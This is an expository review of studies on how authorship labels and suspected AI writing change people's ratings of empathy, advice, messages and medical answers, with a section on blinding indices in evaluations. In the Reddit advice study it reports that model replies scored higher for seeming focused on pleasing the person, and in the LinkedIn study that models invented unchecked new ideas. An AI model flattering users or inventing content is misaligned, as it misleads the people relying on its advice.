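Medical advice is useful if it is right, whoever wrote it, but people may value comfort partly as a sign that somebody cared enough to write. If so, a label should matter more for a sympathetic reply than for the medical answers, where it changed average ratings by less than 0.4 points out of five. Researchers who tested this drew opposite conclusions, although their measurements differ less sharply.

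### The same reply from a person or a machine

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In Study 1a, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, but half of the participants believed that another participant was writing theirs, and half believed that an AI was. GPT-4's prompt asked for three kinds of empathy: understanding what someone feels (cognitive), sharing the feeling (emotional or affective) and caring about the person's well-being (motivational).

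Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025). If you picked one participant at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would have given the higher rating about 60% of the time. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations among 272 people. Rubin and colleagues also found the effect with other models, reply lengths and waiting times. Since a machine wrote all the replies, these results measure only the effect of the label, not whether a person would have comforted anyone better.

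In a later study, the researchers prompted the model to emphasise one kind of empathy at a time. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies showing understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, while replies expressing shared feeling or concern were rated higher when labelled as human. The institute, whose members include Amit Goldenberg, one of the researchers, takes this to mean that people resist the idea that AI could care about them or share their feelings.

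Other psychologists put more weight on the effort empathy takes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that a friend gives up time and energy to listen, which a chatbot does not. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that sympathy helps us predict how close someone will be to us in future, and that it is less predictive when a machine helped to write it. All these accounts fit the finding that many participants would rather wait for a human reply than get an AI's immediately. Some chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, even without replying.

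Some participants who were told that a human wrote the reply suspected that AI had helped, although nobody had suggested it, and they found the reply less empathic and less supportive. The effect of believing that a human wrote the reply without help may therefore be larger than 0.34. But as with the poetry readers, some people may have suspected AI because the reply did not move them.

### Relationship advice with a weak label

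Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the actual and the stated source of advice, as Ruben and colleagues had done with medical answers. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 931 participants each read five pieces, either all with the same label or all without one. They used five-point scales to rate the three kinds of empathy and their satisfaction with the advice, which the researchers call overall quality.

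The machine's advice scored 0.44 points higher for quality, 0.52 higher for cognitive empathy and 0.31 higher for motivational empathy. There was no clear difference in emotional empathy. The next table shows the averages for each label, weighting human and machine advice equally.

| Rating | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.72 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.88 | 3.85 | 3.76 |
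| Emotional empathy | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.27 |
| Motivational empathy | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.00 |

None of the label effects was significant, so Festor and colleagues say their results challenge Rubin's. But the AI label had the lowest average in every row. For quality, the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.038, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.01 the researchers had chosen. With such a strict threshold, and only 218 readers left under the human label and 268 under the AI label, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of 0.13 points, the size Cavalier and colleagues found for patient messages.

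Many readers had also missed the label. When asked at the end to recall their instructions, 288 participants (nearly 31%) chose the wrong answer. As in the Duke study, readers who miss a label reduce its measured effect. If only half of readers notice the label, the measured effect is halved and detecting it takes about four times as many people, so a real effect can easily fail to reach significance.

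Festor and colleagues excluded the 288, but some inattentive readers may have stayed in the sample by guessing correctly. If the question had three options and inattentive readers chose at random, two thirds of them would fail and one third would pass. About 22% of the remaining readers would then not have known the label. A label effect of 0.30 points among those who did know it would shrink to about 0.23 among all the remaining readers.

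Some readers who remembered the label may still have doubted it, because the researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding. The machine's texts averaged 4.40 on a scale where 5 means "definitely human-written", which makes the AI label harder to believe than the human one.

### The same advice with a stronger label

In their second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot, and dropped the group without a label. This time 103 of 616 participants (17%) failed the check.

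The human label now raised quality by 0.31 points and emotional empathy by 0.33, both significant even at the stricter threshold. The p-values for cognitive and motivational empathy were 0.04 and 0.012, again between the two thresholds. The effect on quality was nearly twice the 0.17 points found in the first experiment. A clearer label could plausibly explain the increase, but so could chance.

The paper nevertheless concludes that there was no bias against AI labels, but its second experiment contradicts this. The evidence is much stronger for its other conclusion, that readers rated the machine's advice higher. In the second experiment, they rated its quality 0.59 points higher, a difference almost twice as large as the label effect. If every text had been labelled truthfully, the machine's lead would still have been about 0.28 points. The corresponding lead in the first experiment was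 0.27 points.

A label should influence ratings of emotional empathy most, because readers had to judge whether "the author seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee", and someone who believes a machine wrote the text can hardly agree. Advice with the AI label still averaged 3.08, just above the middle of the scale, so many readers must have either doubted the label or rated how the text sounded. As with naturalness, part of the label's effect on such a rating comes from the wording of the question.

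### Personal messages and their senders

When a friend uses a chatbot to write a thank-you note, readers may judge the friend. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a job applicant's cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, with light editing.

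After participants read the email, the researchers told one group that Alex had written every word and another that a chatbot had generated the whole message. They asked a third group to imagine not knowing which was true, and gave the fourth no information about who wrote it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers standardised these ratings, so 0 is about the average across all four groups.

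| Information about the author | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either is possible | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations higher when Alex was the author than when the chatbot was, a difference about five times the label effect in Rubin's Study 1a. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the Alex version would think better of Alex 88% of the time. Some readers of the chatbot version called Alex lazy and insincere.

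Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes the new material: a post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The results were the same. Participants who knew about the chatbot also thought the sender had made less effort and the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Statistically, the differences in perceived mental effort and accuracy accounted for the entire penalty. That fits the idea that people value a message for the effort of writing it, but readers who already disliked the sender may have assumed less effort for that reason.

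### Default trust in human authorship

Readers who were told nothing about how the message was written thought as well of Alex as those told that Alex wrote every word. Yet 46% of the participants in the first experiment had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Zhu and Molnar conclude that people assume a human author unless something makes them think of AI.

They estimate the strength of suspicion by treating an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average of the impressions under the two known sources. If *p* is the probability that a reader gives to the chatbot, then

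*p* = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94)

or a little over 19%. Applied to readers without information, the formula gives a value slightly below zero, and the 95% interval for the difference in impressions allows at most about 6%.

These figures measure suspicion only if readers lower their opinion of Alex in proportion to it. Someone who thinks a chatbot quite likely wrote the message may still give Alex the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation would be worse than being fooled. The comparison group is also imperfect, because its members read a description of AI chatbots before being told that Alex had written the message, which may have made some of them doubt that Alex wrote it.

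Other experiments also suggest that people assume unlabelled messages are human-written. Cavalier's patients were about as satisfied without a label as with a human label. In the relationship experiment, all four average ratings without a label were closer to those with a human label than to those with an AI label. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to weaken the assumption. The Conversation's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* reports that people who used AI at least every other day formed the same impressions of unlabelled messages as people who rarely or never used it. Russell's experts could recognise machine-written articles when asked, but a person with that skill may not think to use it on a friend's email.

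### Studies that raise the question themselves

Mentioning that a chatbot might have written the message lowered the average impression from 0.43 to 0.13, even though readers had learned nothing about this particular message. The drop was about a fifth as large as when readers were certain a chatbot had written it. Any study that asks about authorship before collecting ratings may lower them in the same way.

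Such studies are therefore a poor guide to how often people suspect machine writing elsewhere. The non-experts in Russell's study, who had to judge every article, suspected about half of the human-written ones. They might never have wondered who wrote the articles if they had read them in a magazine.

In a chatbot evaluation, raters are in roughly the same position as the uncertain group if they have read that some answers are machine-written, or if they guess the source of one answer before scoring the next. A single question about the source, asked after all the ratings, cannot change the scores. If nothing makes raters think about AI, a recognisable style may do little to lower the chatbot's scores.

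A general drop in ratings distorts a comparison only if it is larger for one side. Zhu and Molnar used only machine-written messages, so their experiments don't show how a reminder about AI would affect ratings of human-written ones.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What people rated | Label effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
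| Dora Zhao | The same | 0.47 |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 1 | Quality of advice to someone else | about 0.15, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | Quality of advice to someone else | 0.26 |
| Zhu and Molnar, experiment 1 | Character of the sender | 1.69 |

The strength of the label probably explains part of the difference between Rubin's and Festor's results. Rubin's participants waited a minute for a supposed partner to answer them personally, which is harder to overlook than a line of instructions. Whether participants believed the label also matters. The replies in Study 1a suited both labels, since either a chatbot or a considerate stranger could have sent them, while Festor's texts suited the human label better. Belief hardly mattered in Zhu and Molnar's study, because people imagining a scenario can accept whatever they are told about Alex.

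The effect in Zhu and Molnar's experiments was probably so large because people were rating the sender, Alex. Pasting in a chatbot's text unchanged is direct evidence about Alex's diligence and sincerity, but much weaker evidence of whether the message is well written. The type of message matters too. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2025 study, found that an AI label made a sender seem less warm when the message was a thank-you or an apology, but made no significant difference when the sender was bragging or blaming someone. People expect thanks and apologies to be sincere, so a machine's help detracts more from them.

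It may also matter whether readers need the comfort themselves. Festor's participants judged advice for an imaginary friend. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also asked outsiders to judge replies to other people's experiences. The outsiders rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew the source. But the human and AI replies were worded differently, so the AI's may have been good enough to outweigh any penalty for the AI label. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* reports that human therapy transcripts overtook the AI's in the ratings once readers knew who had written each.

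Participants in both Festor's study and Study 1a saw only one label, so the number of labels cannot explain why the results differ. Seeing only one label could still make both effects look smaller than they are. Someone who sees only AI labels may start to judge replies by what they expect from a machine, so a 4 comes to mean "warm for a chatbot". Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) offer some evidence for this. In their experiments, people found AI more empathic than they had expected, which made its support seem more effective. Readers who see both labels can apply one standard to all the replies, but they may also guess what the study is about and adjust their ratings to look fair.

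## Advice that readers suspect without being told

Most blind evaluations don't label texts as human or machine-written, so raters can only suspect which are which. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of unlabelled texts along with raters' suspicions about who wrote them. They gathered four replies to each of 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personal trainers, counsellors and human resources staff.

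Each rater read two posts and their replies, one reply at a time in random order. They scored every reply from 1 to 7 on six statements, then ranked the four replies to each post twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit over several months. Nobody mentioned AI until the raters had finished. They then saw all eight replies again and flagged those they believed AI had generated.

Raters flagged replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 as machine-written far more often than the human comments, though they flagged about one human comment in five. Yet they rated the models' replies higher for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and fit to the person's situation, and were more willing to seek advice from the same source again. They also ranked the models above the human comments, especially for long-term benefit. Raters flagged GPT-4o more often than GPT-5 but scored it slightly higher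 on almost every measure.

The sixth statement was that the reply seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on objective guidance. The models scored higher on this too. Kumar and colleagues describe the models as better on all six statements, but a high score on this one is a criticism.

### Flagged and still preferred

These results show that raters can prefer machine-written advice even when they often recognise it. Suspicion may still have lowered its ratings. For example, if the machine's replies are one point better and suspicion takes 0.3 points off that lead, they will still be rated 0.7 points higher.

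Raters were asked about AI last, so they may have flagged more replies than they suspected while scoring. By then they had eight replies to compare, and some may not have thought about AI until the question raised the possibility that some replies were machine-written.

The raters must have recognized the models' replies mainly by something other than quality. If they had credited people with the replies they liked, they would have flagged the human comments as machine-written more often, as the poetry readers did with human poems.

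To find out whether suspected replies score lower, we need to compare replies from the same source. Kumar and colleagues do not report this comparison, but *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) does for couple therapy. Its 830 American participants saw 18 short scenes, each with a reply by either a therapist or ChatGPT. They scored each reply on five seven-point items, for a total between 5 and 35, and then guessed who had written it.

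| Actual source | Average score if believed to be a therapist's | Average score if believed to be ChatGPT's | Share believed to be ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 | 51% |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 | 44% |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher overall than the therapists', 27.72 to 26.12. But within each group, replies that participants attributed to ChatGPT scored lower than the rest, by 4.5 points for ChatGPT's and 6.1 points for the therapists', or about one point per item. A machine can therefore score higher on average even though raters give lower scores to the replies they suspect are machine-written, and Kumar's averages could hide the same pattern.

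Hatch's participants may have assumed that ChatGPT wrote the replies they disliked, so this gap does not measure the effect of suspicion. If suspicion did cause the whole gap, it would have widened ChatGPT's lead over the therapists by about 0.4 points, from 1.2 among replies believed to be a therapist's to 1.6 overall. Participants suspected the two sources almost equally often, but the therapists' replies lost more points when suspected. Similar penalties would have put the models at a disadvantage in Kumar's comparison, because raters there suspected the models much more often than the people.

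The pattern also appears with pictures. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged 50 pictures, about half of them AI-generated. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both made by AI. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time.

### Length, warmth and content

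Length may be one reason for the models' lead, because a longer reply has more room for useful advice. It also has more room for signs of who wrote it. Kumar and colleagues report that, for 25 of the posts, the top human comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. The human comments also varied much more. When a 31-year-old with no job and few friends asked how to fix their life, the top comment was a single sentence suggesting work as a fitness instructor. GPT-4o praised the person for reaching out, listed five steps with bold headings, and ended with encouragement.

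The researchers had told both models to write like a typical Reddit commenter and avoid bullet points. GPT-4o used a numbered list instead in that reply, so the instruction did little to hide its usual style.

GPT-4o also did better than the top human comment in a follow-up with 20 newer posts, which it could not have seen in training. It scored 5.98 for effectiveness, compared with 4.73 for the human comment. However, the raters were three of the researchers, who would have been hard to keep blind to which advice was GPT-4o's.

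In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) removed most differences in content and length. For each of eight money problems, they prepared one set of facts, figures, reasons and recommendations, then had it written up in three styles of comparable length:

| Style | Voice | Reasoning | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Impersonal and neutral | Weighs the options and gives if–then recommendations | Anecdotes and emotional validation |
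| Financial planner | Professional, with some use of "I" | Applies financial principles to long-term goals | Anecdotes, slang and emotional stories |
| Online forum | Informal and personal | Draws on experience and rules of thumb | Formal authority and technical language |

Each of 285 American adults rated advice on four problems. One group saw correct labels, another saw false labels and a third saw none. Across the three groups, the planner style scored higher than the AI style on every rating except how well the advice acknowledged risks, nine of ten in all. On a seven-point scale, it led by 0.41 points for readability and 0.24 for trust. Among readers who saw no labels, it scored higher on eight of the ten.

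This does not show that financial planners give better advice than chatbots, because the researchers produced all three versions by drafting and prompting to their own specification of how each source sounds. Their AI style was colder than GPT-4o's reply on Reddit, which began with the kind of emotional validation they had ruled out.

The forum style offers the closest comparison with Kumar's study. Readers found it easier to read than the AI style but thought its source less knowledgeable, and there was no clear difference in overall quality, trust or willingness to follow the advice. So AI's clear lead over forum advice disappeared when both styles gave the same advice at similar length and the AI style left out warmth. The models' advantage on Reddit may have come from the content, length and warmth of their answers, although the difference in topic, money versus self-discipline, could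 also explain the change.

Kapadia and colleagues say that readers who saw no labels could distinguish the styles, but they did not ask anyone to guess the source. The ratings show only that readers preferred one style to another, and someone can find an impersonal text harder to read without suspecting that a machine wrote it.

If readers without labels suspected nothing, and labels mattered as much as they did for medical answers, correct labels should have widened the planner style's lead in overall quality by about 0.3 points. The lead was 0.34 points without labels and 0.39 with correct ones. Readers may already have recognised the AI style, or the labels may not have mattered. The study could also have missed a real effect, because even a change of 0.28 points in the mislabelled group was not statistically significant.

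The paper emphasizes the false labels, which raised the overall quality rating of AI-style advice by 0.40 points compared with no label. The correct label raised it by 0.30 points. Only the 0.40-point increase was significant, but the two increases are too close to show that false labels had a distinct effect.

### How the rest of the set changes a guess

Kumar's second study used GPT-4o's reply and the top human comment for 25 of the posts. GPT-5 made two edited versions of each, one on its own and one using suggestions from the first study's raters. Another 49 people with similar jobs then rated the edited replies, four per post, and flagged those they thought AI had generated.

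They flagged the replies that began as GPT-4o text about a quarter of the time, hardly more often than the first raters had flagged untouched human comments. They flagged the edited human comments even less often.

The editing may have made GPT-4o's text seem more human. For example, the instructions for using raters' suggestions asked for a natural Reddit comment without colons or dashes. But the second study also had different raters, used only half of the original posts, and included no untouched human comments. The first raters saw GPT-4o's replies next to such comments, which made the contrast easy to notice.

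Signal detection theory shows how this could reduce flags. Suppose machine-written replies seem, on average, one standard deviation more artificial than human ones (d′ = 1), and a rater flags any reply that seems at least half a standard deviation more artificial than the average reply in the set.

| Set of replies | Machine-written replies flagged | Human-written replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Half human, half machine | 50% | 16% |
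| All machine | 31% | None in the set |

The machine's replies are the same in both rows, and the rater can tell them from human ones equally well. Only the average has changed, and the rater's threshold has shifted with it. A rater who knew that every reply was machine-written would instead flag them all.

A low flag rate is weak evidence that raters could not recognise a chatbot, because they may have had no human answer to compare with the chatbot's. In Kumar's second study, every reply was partly a model's work, so it isn't clear what a correct flag would be.

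Raters least often flagged as machine-written the human comments edited with suggestions, but ranked them last for both overall effectiveness and long-term benefit. The human comments that GPT-5 edited on its own ranked first for overall effectiveness. They averaged 317 words, compared with 120 for those edited with suggestions, even though the instructions had asked for minimal changes. Their extra content may have mattered more to raters than any suspicion.

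Some of these long replies also kept obvious traces of their human origin. The one about becoming a fitness instructor still began without a capital letter and used "ppl" for "people", then went on to bullet points and a crisis line. The opening may have led a reader to think a person had written the whole reply.

Readers' beliefs about a set of texts can also affect how they treat a suspicious one. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from profiles that were all human-written. In one experiment, readers who were told that AI had generated every profile gave the same average rating, 66.6 out of 100, as those told that the hosts had written them.

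In another experiment, 208 readers saw profiles that earlier readers had found either AI-like or human-like. One group believed that the hosts had written all the profiles. A second group learned that AI had generated some of them, but not which ones.

| What readers were told | Trust in human-like profiles | Trust in AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI generated some of the profiles | 71.5 | 70.3 |

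Learning that the set was mixed lowered trust in the AI-like profiles by 3.1 points relative to the human-like ones. When readers also had to guess the source before rating trust, the relative drop was 5.0 points. The texts stayed the same and the researchers assigned readers to groups at random, so this is better evidence that suspicion affects ratings than a correlation between guesses and scores would be.

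The effect without labels was small, though, and significant only when the analysis controlled for how trusting each reader was in general. It came more from higher trust in the human-like profiles than from lower trust in the AI-like ones, so readers may trust a text more for seeming human, as well as less for seeming artificial.

Kumar's raters heard nothing about AI while they were scoring, so suspicion may have lowered the models' ratings only a little. The same replies could score lower in a study where raters know from the start that some answers are human and some are machine-written.

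Context may also raise suspicion outside experiments. In the critical Amazon reviews that Dibia studied, reviewers suspected that AI had written the book in 35% of reviews of bestsellers about generative AI, compared with less than 6% in every other category. The subject of these books may have made readers think of AI, but the books may also be more likely to contain machine-written text. The 35% is also based on only 37 reviews.

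### Readers who say they judge by whether a post sounds like AI

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) studied a more subtle use of AI, revising existing posts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, revise six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants rated four unlabeled posts, one original and three AI-altered. Participants then judged whether each post was entirely human-written, and finally answered questions about what they had based their ratings on.

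On average, the altered posts scored 0.02 points higher for trust on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Joos and colleagues say the difference was small because readers could hardly detect the changes, since only 49% of their judgments were correct. But that figure includes every "don't know" as a failure. When readers did give a verdict, they suspected AI in 50% of the altered posts and 25% of the originals. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, higher than the 0.46 for the members of the public whom Kalashnikova and colleagues tested.

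So readers suspected the altered posts more often. If suspicion lowered a rating by 0.3 points, the altered posts would lose less than 0.1 points relative to the originals. The interval is too wide to rule out a loss that small, and better writing could have offset it. The lack of an average difference therefore does not show that suspicion had no effect.

About 64% of participants agreed that they had judged posts partly by how much they sounded like AI. The more strongly people agreed, the lower they tended to rate altered posts compared with the human one. The correlation was −0.18 for trust and −0.15 for transparency, the sense that a post openly shares enough information to be judged. Both correlations are weak, and the stronger one accounts for about 3% of the variation between people.

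Participants described how they had judged the posts only after rating them and answering questions about AI. Looking for signs of AI may have made some of them trust the posts less, but someone who had simply found a post hollow could also have decided only then that it had sounded like AI, and remembered this as the reason for the low rating.

Taste could also explain the correlation. People who dislike polished, formulaic posts may notice them more readily and rate them low whoever wrote them. Joos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate suspicion and that the result is only a correlation. A better test would be to tell a random half of readers beforehand that AI had altered some of the posts, as in the Airbnb experiment.

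Comparing different versions of the posts gives the opposite pattern. Readers recognised AI in 49% of Claude's versions and 37% of Gemma's, yet trusted Claude's more, by 0.18 points. They also recognised AI more often when the instruction was to fit the post to LinkedIn and add a new idea than when it was only to refine it (49% against 39%), but rated the versions with a new idea 0.23 points higher for trust. As with GPT-4o on Reddit, the versions that were easier to recognise also had something readers liked.

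When the models were asked not to sound like AI, readers still recognised AI in 45% of the posts, more than when the models were only asked to refine the text. Greater trust was not a sign of greater accuracy, because the models had invented the new ideas and the people who wrote the original posts had never checked them.

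## A medical benchmark whose raters were not blind

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the names from answers makes raters blind, and found that it did not. Many evaluations of chatbots rely on this method.

The benchmark used 50 questions about mouth cancer from a German clinical guideline to test six systems. One was a version of GPT-5 that could look things up in the guideline before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Another searched the scientific literature, and the other four relied on what they had learned in training. Each system answered every question three times. Three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored the 900 answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, knowing the systems only by the letters A to F.

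The system with the guideline scored 3.80 for accuracy, compared with an average of 2.83 for the rest, but the experts could easily have identified it despite the letter labels. It cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, while the others cited it in 6.0% to 25.3% of theirs.

### Removing the citations

In a second round, Vollmer and colleagues had five models answer with and without retrieval, and compared each model's two sets of answers. For retrieval, a program searched the guideline and added the five most relevant passages to the question. Another program then deleted citations and other references to the source from all the answers. The researchers read 50 answers to check that no medical content had been lost.

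The three experts scored the cleaned answers and guessed, for each one, whether the model had used the guideline. They were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. All of the answers were machine-written, so this result is no evidence that the experts could tell a chatbot's answer from a colleague's.

The experts could have identified most of the answers written with retrieval just by comparing the lengths of the two versions. Answers averaged 264 words with retrieval and 484 without it, and the version with retrieval was longer in only 4% of the 250 pairs. The researchers suspect that the experts also recognised the answers written with retrieval because they were more complete and closer to the guideline. The first round may also have helped by showing the experts what answers based on the guideline look like.

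### What replaced the ratings

The experts rated answers with retrieval 0.61 points higher for accuracy. Some of that lead may come from their expectations, because they knew which answers had used the guideline and probably thought using it helps. Nobody has measured how much such a belief adds to a rating. If it added 0.3 points, as much as a physician label added to empathy ratings, it would account for 0.29 of the 0.61 points. It would have to add 0.63 points to account for the whole lead.

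Vollmer and colleagues see another sign of bias in the ratings of the first round's GPT-5 system, whose score rose from 3.80 to 4.78 when the experts rated its answers again. This is weak evidence, because the experts rated every system more generously in the second round. Their average rating across all 650 answers in that round was 4.41, which is possible only if the scores of the four models without retrieval had also risen by at least a point.

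The researchers stopped using the experts' ratings to argue that retrieval improves answers. They turned to three other measures and gave most weight to those that depend least on anyone's judgment:

- **Retrieval logs.** The search placed the right part of the guideline among its first five passages 92% of the time. The rate of citations that a reader could trace to those passages rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model.
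- **A yes-or-no check for false content.** Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with the reference answer and marked any that contradicted it or made things up. It marked 42% of the answers without retrieval and 4% of those with it.
- **Accuracy scores from Claude.** These were 0.64 points higher with retrieval.

The logs are the most independent measure, but they don't measure whether the answers became more accurate. A model given no passages cannot cite them, so its citation rate had to be 0%. Vollmer and colleagues accept this and treat the citations as evidence that readers can check an answer, which is a different benefit from accuracy.

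The evidence that retrieval improved the answers therefore still depends on Claude's judgement, which the researchers had validated by its agreement with the same three experts. If the experts favoured answers with retrieval because they recognised them, Claude may have done so too, since it read the same cleaned text, in which the difference in length remained. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain in accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.48 points. The drop in false content is more convincing, because it was very large and Claude had a reference answer to check against.

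### Raters who guessed wrong too often

Raters in another 2026 study made the opposite kind of error. Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, studied exercises for people distressed by flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Patients work through a list of feared situations, such as going out without makeup, from easiest to hardest. GPT-5 wrote 72 of these lists for invented patients, and specialists wrote 18.

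Three psychologists scored all 90 lists. The researchers told them that trainees had written the lists, so the psychologists had little reason to think about AI. The machine's lists averaged 4.66 out of 5 for overall quality, and the specialists' lists averaged 4.61. The specialists did better only at covering the full range of difficulty.

Afterwards, the researchers revealed that AI had written some of the lists. They showed the psychologists 18 pairs of lists, one by GPT-5 and one by a specialist for the same patient, and asked them to pick GPT-5's. The psychologists were right in 17 of 54 choices, or 31.5%, significantly below chance (p = 0.009). An earlier study by some of the same researchers used GPT-4 and lists for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and its raters were right 67% to 94% of the time.

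Blinding protects a comparison only if raters are equally likely to suspect either side's answers of being machine-written, so consistently wrong guesses break it just as consistently right ones do. A rater who takes every machine-written list for a specialist's, and every specialist's list for a machine's, has still separated the two groups perfectly. If this rater marks down whatever seems machine-written, only the specialists lose points, and the machine looks better than it is.

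These psychologists may not have shared a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. One of them got 10 of 18 pairs right, another 6 and the third 1. Without the third, the total is 16 of 36, which is consistent with guessing. The machine's list was also always at the top of the screen, so someone who tended to pick the lower list as the machine's would have been wrong nearly every time.

Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the raters expected AI to do worse and so credited the better list to a person. But doing so would consistently mislead them only if they usually preferred the machine's list, and the two kinds of list received almost equal overall scores.

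### Bang's blinding index

Medical researchers often summarise guesses like these with Bang's blinding index:

B = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

If 50 of 100 people guess right, 20 guess wrong and 30 say they don't know, B is 0.30. An older index by James and colleagues gives a lot of weight to "don't know" answers. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that Bang and colleagues preferred to give most weight to definite guesses, because people may say "don't know" just to seem balanced.

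When nobody answers "don't know", the index depends only on *p*, the share of guesses that are right:

B = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

For the guideline benchmark, B = 2 × 0.985 − 1 = 0.97

For the therapy exercises, B = 2 × 17/54 − 1 = −0.37

A value of 1 means that every guess was right, 0 is what random guessing would give, and −1 means that every guess was wrong. Researchers calculate the index separately for each group in a trial. In a chatbot study, this means one value for the machine's answers and one for the human answers:

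| How the rater guesses | B for machine answers | B for human answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixes up every source | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Calls everything machine-written | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater who calls every answer machine-written is as suspicious as possible, but equally suspicious of human and machine answers. The rater's separate accuracies on the two kinds of answer reveal this habit, while their average does not distinguish it from random guessing.

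The average has a use of its own. For machine answers, the index is twice the true positive rate minus 1. For human answers, it is 1 minus twice the false positive rate. The average of the two is therefore

true positive rate − false positive rate

Multiplying this gap by the penalty for suspected answers gives the amount by which suspicion distorts a comparison. With a penalty of 0.3 points and an average index of −0.37, suspicion would raise the machine's score by 0.11 points relative to the human one. It probably did not distort the psychologists' scores, because the psychologists rated the answers before they knew that AI was involved.

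Researchers disagree about what counts as successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats blinding index values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing and values of −0.2 or below as "opposite guess". *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, says that an index of 0.30 or less generally indicates success. The therapy raters' −0.37 would count as success under the second rule, even though the same paper notes that −1 can mean unblinding in the opposite direction.

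### Does a right guess mean that blinding failed?

Raters can correctly guess how an answer was produced from its quality alone. In the guideline benchmark, the top accuracy score, 5 out of 5, meant that an answer fully agreed with the guideline. An expert who had just given that score therefore had good reason to guess that the model had used the guideline.

Drug trials have the same difficulty, which is why the CONSORT group dropped its request for such checks. The checklist in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) covers whom the researchers blinded, how they did it and how similar the treatments were, but not whether people could guess which treatment was given.

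Other researchers still want such tests. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* argues that researchers should check whether blinding worked, because knowing the treatment can change a trial's results. It adds that most trials never check. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* notes that some guidelines have endorsed the Bang and James indices.

Some right guesses also clearly come from a leak. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* mentions a trial of zinc for the common cold in which blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste. A patient can recognise that taste whether or not zinc helps a cold. Asking people for their reasons, as *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* did, can help researchers tell the two kinds of guess apart, although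 raters may not know what gave an answer away.

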